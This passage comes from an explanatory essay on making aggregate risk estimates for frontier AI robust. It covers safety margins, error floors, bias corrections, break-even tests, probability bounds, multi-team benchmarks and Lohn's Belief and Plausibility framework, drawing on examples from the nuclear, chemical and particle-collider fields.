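| New technology and significant time pressure, but safety still comes first | about 2 |
| The same, but cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety | about 4 |
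| Extreme time pressure, and technology well beyond past experience | up to 9 |

Many people would put frontier AI in one of the last two rows. The developer in the two-route example would then have to multiply 0.007 by 5 or 10, giving 0.035 or 0.07. Staying within the tolerance of 0.01 would require a calculated risk of at most 0.002 or 0.001.

These multiples are rough. The nuclear figure depends on three accidents, and the Shuttle figure depends on treating NASA's retrospective estimates as true. For the Delta rocket, the data imply almost no extra risk, but the table still gives about 1. Benjamin and colleagues also restrict the table to systems whose known risks come from a full assessment and agree with long experience of similar systems, a condition that no AI assessment meets.

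The margins also overlap with recalibration, because both correct for risks that people knew about but underrated. An assessor who raises every input to offset optimism and then multiplies the total by 5 has partly corrected the same error twice.

### Minimum values for joint errors

Nuclear analysts sometimes set a minimum for a product of probabilities. If three operator errors have probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.005, the product is 5 in ten million. Few people would believe that any crew is that reliable. NRC guidance suggested that the joint probability should not normally go below about 0.00001, because it is hard to rule out every other shared cause, such as an operator's heart attack. Here, that minimum raises the estimate by a factor of 20.

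A minimum also stops small biases from compounding. If all three probabilities should be twice as high, correcting them raises the product eightfold to 4 in a million. That is still below the minimum, so the figure in the assessment doesn't change.

*Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) argues against applying the minimum everywhere. Neither 0.00001 nor the looser 0.000001 that some analysts use has a particular technical basis. If two combinations of errors both get the minimum because the same heart attack could cause either, the model adds them and counts the heart attack twice. The minimum also gives a scenario with two chances to recover the same probability as one with five, so analysts can't tell which is more dangerous.

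They recommend keeping the calculated values in the main model and using the minimum as a sensitivity test. If the total then exceeds the limit, analysts should study the scenarios responsible and ask what could make the crew fail repeatedly. The same approach seems right for AI safeguards. An assessor could ask whether the verdict would hold if every combination of safeguards failed at least, say, one time in a thousand, without claiming that this is the true figure.

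### Errors in the correction itself

Suppose an estimate is the product of ten factors, and evidence suggests that each factor is too low by 0.10 in natural-log units, give or take 0.05. The corrections add up to 1.0, so the analyst multiplies the estimate by e^1.0, or about 2.7. The uncertainty in this combined correction depends on whether the ten individual corrections have errors in common.

| Errors in the ten corrections | Error in the sum | Correction to the total | Range |
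|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.16 | 2.7 | 2.3 to 3.2 |
| Shared | 0.50 | 2.7 | 1.6 to 4.5 |

All ten corrections usually come from the same evidence, such as one team's score on one set of test questions, so their errors are shared. If the 0.05 is a standard deviation, the 95 per cent range is about 1.0 to 7.2. With twenty factors, the correction would be 7.4 and the range in the table would become 2.7 to 20.

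The correction is still probably worth making. It brings the total closer to the truth, in proportional terms, as long as the real bias is more than half the assumed one. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the chance of that is about 84 per cent. In the other 16 per cent of cases the correction makes the estimate worse, as EPRI's suggested reduction of the reactor estimate may have done.

### Correcting the total or the parts

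If similar assessments have known outcomes, correcting the total is usually more accurate than correcting each factor. Suppose 16 earlier ten-factor assessments were too low by 1.0 natural log units on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error of that average is 0.8 ÷ √16, or 0.2, so the correction multiplies the total by 2.7, with a range of 2.2 to 3.3. Correcting each factor gives a much wider range, 1.6 to 4.5, because it scales up a small bias measured on single factors. Correcting the total also accounts for missing routes and dependence between factors, which corrections to individual factors would leave out.

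The check on ransomware payments described earlier is a comparison of this kind. The outside estimate was about 1.36 times the total that the model implied. Spread evenly over the model's twelve factors, the gap is about 2.5 per cent per factor, which is too small to find by examining the factors one at a time.

A correction to the total can't be carried over to a model with a different structure. If the errors come from the inputs, a 2.7-fold correction learned from ten-factor models would be far too large for a three-factor model, where the same bias in each factor requires a correction of only 1.35. Correcting the total also leaves every route's share of the risk unchanged, so it does not help a developer decide which safeguard to improve. Correcting the components is better for that decision, or when there is plenty of data on individual components.

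### Which corrections can work for AI

AI assessors have no record of outcomes for catastrophic risks, so they can't correct the total with the method from the example of 16 assessments. Insurers can check a flood model against past floods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the catastrophes in AI risk models have not happened and that near misses are poorly documented. Participants in their workshop thought that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds, because each covers only some of the routes to harm. A lower bound can't show that a risk is below a limit, though it can help to compare safeguards.

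Scoring experts is practical now. Cooke's studies used panels of 4 to 21 people and 7 to 17 test questions, so the nine specialists in the ransomware study would have made a typical panel. Murray and colleagues gave their experts simple calibration exercises and had experienced forecasters question their reasoning. But *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* compared the experts' answers and ranges with the group's consensus instead of known answers, so an expert who was right when everyone else was too low would look unreliable.

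Suitable test questions would have answers within months. Examples include how many hacking tasks the next model will solve and how many new software flaws a public database will list. A language model acting as an expert could answer hundreds of them, if the answers were not in its training data. Jackson and colleagues note that public forecasting benchmarks do not yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. Even a good score on such questions would be only indirect evidence about estimates of events that have never happened.

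Touzet and colleagues call Bayesian updating the natural framework for AI risk, since developers keep testing their models and seeing new behaviour. It works best for frequent events. A service with millions of users can measure within days how often refusals fail. For severe harm there are few or no events, and the system changes before much experience builds up. Suppose a model has run for 1,000 weeks across many customers without serious misuse, so the upper limit on the rate is 0.003 per week. If its successor is so different that only a tenth of that experience counts, the successor's limit is 0.03 per week.

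Records of AI incidents in 2026 could help most with the early and middle steps of a model, but mainly if they included more information. Calculating a rate from a count of incidents requires the number of uses, the E in the updating formula. Jackson and colleagues list other gaps. Developers may publicise successes and not failures, and reports often leave out which AI tools the attackers used. Databases of software flaws usually do not record whether AI played a part, and sources differ widely on the damage. As AI becomes part of ordinary hacking, data on attacks without AI will get scarcer, and researchers may have to run trials to find out how much difference AI makes.

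Incident reports could be especially useful for estimating how often safeguards fail together, which tests of single safeguards can't show. But the reports would have to include attacks that a safeguard stopped. Suppose 100 attackers get past a model's refusals and 10 of them also get past account screening, so the true conditional failure rate is 10 per cent. If the developer reports all 10 but only a fifth of the 90 that screening stopped, the public record has 28 cases and the rate appears to be 36 per cent. Someone using the record would also underestimate how many attackers get past the refusals.

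## How to show that an aggregate estimate is robust

An aggregate estimate is robust for a decision if the decision would stay the same under every bias, dependence and change of model that nobody can reasonably rule out. The definition mentions a decision because the same figure can be good enough for one decision but not for another. Suppose a funder would pay for research into preventing AI catastrophe if the risk were above 0.1 per cent. Carlsmith's original six estimates multiply to 5.1 per cent, and the odds of every step would have to be divided by nearly four to bring the result below that threshold. But if a decision depends on whether the risk is above 10 per cent, raising the odds of every step by about 40 per cent is enough to change the decision.

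An uncertainty interval shows only how far the result moves when the inputs vary in the way the analyst assumed, so a narrow interval does not make an estimate robust. For example, the range from the bowtie model of losing control of AI became about five times as wide when its inputs were all assumed to rise and fall together. A very uncertain estimate can still be robust. If every defensible version of an analysis puts a risk between 0.0001 and 0.005, and the tolerance is 0.01, the risk is below the tolerance despite the fiftyfold uncertainty.

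The NRC's draft guidance has analysts look for uncertainties that could change the verdict even when the estimate already meets the limit. It sorts doubts about the model by whether they affect a single event, several events, the logical structure, or a combination of these. If the verdict is not robust, the plant's operator can refine the analysis, change the proposal, or add protective measures and monitoring, and an AI developer can do the same.

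### The break-even test

In a break-even test, the assessor calculates how large a shared bias would have to be to change the decision, then judges whether a bias of that size is plausible. If every right value is x times its estimate, a total P with elasticity k becomes roughly P × xᵏ. Setting this equal to the tolerance T gives

x = (T/P)^(1/k)

In the two-route example, P is 0.007, T is 0.01 and k is 2.29, so x is about 1.17, which is the 17 per cent bias found earlier. The table gives x for other cases.

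| Tolerance ÷ estimate | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 6 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

An estimate ten times below the tolerance is fairly safe if single points of failure account for the risk. If the risk comes from six safeguards failing together, true failure probabilities about 50 per cent higher than estimated are enough to push the risk above the tolerance, because the errors multiply.

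The formula can make an assessment look safer than it is, because the elasticity rises with the bias as the probabilities of long cut sets grow faster than those of short ones. Suppose disaster can result from one event with probability 0.001, or from six other events occurring together, each with probability 0.1. The six-event cut set contributes only one in a million to the risk, so the elasticity is close to 1. With a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives a break-even factor of 9.9. The correct factor is 4.2, because a bias that large makes the six-event cut set contribute more than half the risk. Unless the bias is small, the assessor should rerun the whole model.

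Evidence from other assessments can help a developer judge whether a 17 per cent bias is plausible. The assessor described earlier, with 200 recorded predictions, gave estimates that were too low by much more than that. In the ransomware study, human and simulated experts differed by less than 17 per cent on probabilities but by much more on quantities. Neither comparison comes from the two-route example, but a developer would need a good reason to believe that its own team was more accurate. If the shared error is typically about 20 per cent in either direction, the chance that it exceeds the break-even amount in the dangerous direction is about 22 per cent. This calculation should include only the shared part of the error.

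The developer can also work backwards. If the correct component values were all 50 per cent higher than the estimates, the verdict would hold only if the estimated total were below about 0.0039 instead of 0.007.

A grouped joint-bias test, which shifts only the estimates that share a source, will usually give a larger break-even bias than shifting every estimate. But bias and dependence can also occur together. The earlier limit allowed screening to fail up to 25 per cent of the time once an attacker has beaten the refusals. If the other four inputs should each be 10 per cent higher, that limit drops to 16 per cent. A developer who tested the bias and the dependence separately might pass both tests and still have an assessment that fails when both problems are present.

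### Probability bounds

Break-even tests need a model with definite numbers, but probability bounds analysis lets the assessor leave some of the numbers open and calculate the range of results that the rest allow. Ferson and colleagues describe a probability box, or p-box, for a quantity such as damage in dollars. It is a pair of curves that give, at each value x, the lowest and highest possible probability that the quantity is x or less. The true distribution can lie anywhere between them.

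In the two-route example, leaving open how refusal and screening failures are related gave a probability of serious misuse between 0.005 and 0.025 (from the Fréchet bounds). Suppose the developer also wants to know the chance of misuse that costs more than $20 million, and is confident only that such misuse costs $2 million on average. Damage can't be negative, so a result that Markov proved in the nineteenth century applies:

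P(damage ≥ x) ≤ mean ÷ x

The chance that a given misuse costs more than $20 million is therefore at most 10 per cent. If the developer also knows the standard deviation, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality gives a tighter limit:

P(damage ≥ mean + t) ≤ variance ÷ (variance + t²)

With a standard deviation of $3 million, this limit is 9 ÷ (9 + 18²), or 2.7 per cent.

| What the developer assumes about damage | Chance that a misuse costs over $20 million | Overall chance of such a misuse |
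|---|---|---|
| Mean of $2 million | 0 to 10% | 0 to 0.0025 |
| The same mean, standard deviation of $3 million | 0 to 2.7% | 0 to 0.0007 |
| Lognormal with that mean and standard deviation | 0.4% | 0.00002 to 0.0001 |

If the tolerance for misuse this damaging is 0.005, the model passes on the first row, and nobody needs to argue about the shape of the damage curve or how the safeguards depend on each other. If the tolerance is 0.0002, the model passes only with the lognormal assumption. The verdict then depends on how rare very large losses are, the part of a distribution with the least data.

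The common objection is that such bounds are often too wide to guide a decision. The lower limit is zero in two of the three rows, and the highest upper limit is more than a hundred times the lowest non-zero figure in the table. A developer choosing between two safeguards would often find that their ranges overlap almost completely.

Some of the width of an interval estimate comes from the arithmetic and is avoidable. In *An Imprecise Fault Tree Approach to Quantifying Reliability Bounds*, Belkacem, Lounis and colleagues explain that ordinary interval arithmetic treats each appearance of an uncertain number as a separate number. If x is between 1 and 2, then x − x is 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. Affine arithmetic keeps track of repeated inputs. When the team used it on a fault tree for corrosion in a boiler's water supply, the interval was 22.7 per cent narrower,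 and in a second test the reduction was 28.7 per cent.

However, their version of this fix drops the products of small uncertain terms, so the range it gives can leave out possible values. Suppose a monitor misses an attack with a probability p between 0.1 and 0.4, and the assessor wants the chance that it misses one attack and catches the next, p(1 − p). The true range is 0.09 to 0.24. Ordinary interval arithmetic gives 0.06 to 0.36, which is too wide but contains every possible value. Affine arithmetic without the product terms gives about 0.11 to 0.26, which is narrower but leaves out the possible values below 0.11. An assessor who wants a guarantee that the range contains every possible value has to add an allowance for the dropped terms.

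The rest of the width reflects what the developer doesn't know, which a single number would hide. The bounds also help the developer decide what to find out. In the example, learning the standard deviation of the damage cuts the upper limit nearly fourfold, and so would evidence that refusals and screening fail independently. But the bounds can be wrong if the inputs held fixed are wrong. The range from 0.005 to 0.025 assumes that every failure rate is exactly right and that there are only two routes.

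### A second model and a second team

An assessor can test a model's structure by dividing the same question in a different way. In the example, dividing route 1 by type of attacker as well as by safeguard raised the total above the tolerance without changing either safeguard's average failure rate.

The new version of the estimate should draw on different evidence where possible, because two models that use the same wrong estimate of attackers' skill will give similar answers despite the error. It should also come from someone who doesn't know the first answer, whereas Carlsmith already knew his when he made his three-step version.

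Another check is to estimate the overall probability directly. People should write down this estimate before they see the product of their component estimates, since the product will otherwise anchor them. Direct estimates have biases of their own, so a gap between the two figures doesn't show which is wrong. Averaging them would hide the problem, so it is better to look for the cause. If an expert's direct estimate is five times the product, perhaps the expert has in mind a route that the model omits, or gave unconditional probabilities for the later steps instead of conditional ones.

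Having several teams analyse the same system tests both the structure and the inputs of an estimate. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a series of these benchmark exercises in the 1980s. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) summarises four of them, on systems reliability, common-cause failures, human error and sequences of events. In the exercise on common-cause failures, ten teams studied the backup water supply of the Grohnde nuclear reactor in Germany (*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, 1987). Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the exercise on human error (Poucet, 1988, *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*).

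In the exercise on systems reliability, the teams' own error ranges were much narrower than the spread of the values that different teams used, which matters for anyone who relies on one team's range. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) cites this finding and reports a similar, later exercise from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams assessed one ammonia storage plant, and six of them estimated how often particular accidents would happen.

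| Accident | Highest estimated frequency ÷ lowest |
|---|---|
| Break in a 10-inch refrigerated pipe | 6 |
| Major leak from the main supply pipe | 26 |
| Rupture of the refrigerated storage tank | 100 |
| Failure of the ship loading arm | 615 |
| Failure of the truck loading arm | 14,000 |

The median ratio across the eleven accidents that the teams had in common was 44. If the teams' errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a typical team would be off from the median by a factor of four or five. A verdict that changes when the total rises by 43 per cent, as in the two-route example, is not robust to errors of that size.

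Much of the disagreement came from choices about structure. For the main supply pipe, the teams' failure rates per metre differed by less than a factor of ten, but the lengths they counted ranged from 10 to 1,000 metres. Some teams allowed for pipes being in use only part of the time and others didn't. Teams sometimes took different figures from the same database. Lauridsen and colleagues note that different ways of dividing up a system should give similar frequencies in theory, but can bias the result in practice.

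Even so, some conclusions were robust. The six teams nearly agreed on which accidents were most likely, and fully agreed that the rupture of a truck's tank was among the least likely. They also all found the risk from the plant as a whole unacceptable, using a made-up population that was denser than the real one. For accidents with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year, their estimates of the number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000, but even the lowest was above the limit of 10. The estimates would have been much less useful for deciding how far from the plant to allow houses. If one of the pressurised tanks burst, the lethal zone would extend 570 metres on one team's figures and 3,800 metres on another's.

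Agreement between teams is weaker evidence if they all use the same data and methods. *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* describes a later study of human error in nuclear control rooms, which therefore compared predictions with how real crews performed in a simulator. In a follow-up study that the NRC published, several teams applied each method, so the researchers could separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people using it. AI developers could easily copy this design by having two teams each build one risk model with each of two methods. The four results would show whether the estimate depends more on the team or on the method.

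### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these tests can still leave an error that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster only on the condition that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

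Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that its argument has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and that if it is flawed, the disaster has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so making its calculation more precise would hardly change the overall estimate.

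Ord and colleagues apply this to fears that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One safety study put the chance that a collider at Brookhaven in the United States would produce a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. Reaching that figure took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the estimated risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰ at a conference on catastrophic risks. Such a number can only describe what follows from the theory, because nobody can be that sure they applied the theory correctly.

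Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already close to zero, an undiscovered flaw is more likely to mean that the risk is higher than lower, because almost any other value is higher. For a middling estimate such as Carlsmith's 5 per cent, doubt about the argument could move the figure in either direction.

Putting numbers into the formula is much harder than accepting it. Ord and colleagues split the chance that an argument is sound into three parts: whether the theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. For calculations, they cite dosing errors in hospitals, which occur in about 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations despite the stakes. For scientific papers as a whole, they cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Models can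 fail even when experts build them. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

The probability of disaster given a flawed argument is even harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what it should be. It depends on what counts as a flaw. If an assessor counts every slip, most arguments are flawed but most flaws are harmless. Counting only flaws that overturn the conclusion lowers the chance of a flaw and raises the chance of disaster given one. Multiplying the two probabilities is meaningless unless both use the same definition. In the Brookhaven case, a real flaw proved harmless. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers noticed that the safety argument had relied on the Earth's survival so far, which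 anyone alive to make the argument would observe however great the danger. When they corrected for this, the upper limit on the risk was even lower than before, at one in a trillion per year.

A break-even calculation avoids having to guess the unknown term. If d is the chance that the argument is flawed, the verdict holds as long as

P(X given not A) < (T − (1 − d) × P) ÷ d

In the two-route example, with a 5 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, the risk given a flaw has to be below 6.7 per cent, which a developer might be able to defend. Suppose instead that five safeguards have a calculated joint failure probability of 1 in 100,000, the tolerance is 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a flaw is still 5 per cent. The risk given a flaw then has to be below about 0.18 per cent, which is much harder to defend. A sixth safeguard that brings the calculated figure down to 1 in a million raises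 this limit only to about 0.20 per cent, so the developer would do better to reduce the doubt about the argument.

One way to show that an aggregate estimate is robust is to give an independent argument for the same conclusion. Ord and colleagues praise a study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for layering its arguments, so that each covers the case where the one before it fails. The first is that any black holes would evaporate. The second is that black holes that failed to evaporate could not shed their electric charge, which the dangerous scenario requires them to do. The third is that if they could, old stars would already have been destroyed. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and setting up one team to assess the risk and another to argue that it is real.

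They also apply their reasoning to their own argument. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that their argument was wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10 per cent would raise the estimate to about one in ten million. But a critic with no evidence could use the same arithmetic to raise any tiny estimate just by expressing doubt, so a critic should describe a way the argument might fail. An assessor who has already added a margin for unknown risks should also avoid counting the same doubt twice.

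### Uncertainty without a single probability

Some researchers think asking for a probability is itself a problem. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. One side certainly has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have a star, so its Plausibility is 4/6. Someone asked for a probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides we have seen. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes entirely from ignorance, and Lohn argues that we are mostly ignorant about catastrophic AI risk.

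Lohn proposes describing an expert's view with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the corresponding probability is C ÷ (C + N). Because this probability leaves out I, an expert who gives a 25 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 could have little ignorance or a lot.

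| C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The expert in the top row knows a great deal and thinks the outcome is a matter of chance, while the expert in the bottom row knows almost nothing. The second expert's 25 per cent is the ratio of two tiny numbers, so raising C from 0.001 to 0.002 would move it to 40 per cent. An assessor could tell from the full row, but not from the 25 per cent alone, that the estimate is not robust.

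Lohn also suggests that people who seem to disagree may still agree on some things. In one study, a group worried about AI gave a probability of extinction 250 times higher than a group of sceptics did. The two groups could in principle have the same Belief in a catastrophe and differ only in how strong they think the evidence against it is, but nobody asked them the questions that would show whether this is true.

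The method has its own problem with compounding. Suppose two experts have Beliefs of 15 and 20 per cent in a catastrophe and no evidence against one. Under the standard rule for combining independent evidence, their joint Belief is 32 per cent, because each expert adds to the case. If the remaining 85 and 80 per cent instead count as evidence against a catastrophe, the joint Belief is about 4 per cent. Ten experts with a Belief of 15 per cent each and no evidence against would reach a joint Belief of 80 per cent. If all ten had read the same few articles, the rule would count the same evidence ten times. Lohn recommends a different rule, closer to an average, for experts who share their evidence, and acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange and varied results.

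The main reply to Lohn is that decisions still require comparisons. Suppose a government can spend $10 million on a measure that would prevent a loss of $1 billion. On average, the measure is worth its cost if the chance of the loss is above 1 per cent. In the bottom row of the table, Belief is well below 1 per cent and Plausibility is far above it, so officials need some further rule. If they act whenever Plausibility is high, they will pay for protection against almost every unstudied danger, since the Plausibility of such dangers is close to 100 per cent. If they act only when Belief is high, they will ignore new dangers until the evidence is strong, which may be too late. With a limited budget they also have to rank the dangers, and any ranking gives some weight to ignorance, as a probability does.

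Lohn accepts part of this, and advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the risk and how strong it is against it. Sometimes the answers are enough to make the decision. If an expert's Belief is 2 per cent, above the 1 per cent threshold, the $10 million measure is worth buying however officials treat the expert's ignorance, and if Plausibility is 0.5 per cent, it isn't. When the threshold lies between Belief and Plausibility, officials know that their decision depends on how they treat that ignorance, and they can ask what it would cost to find out more before they spend the money.
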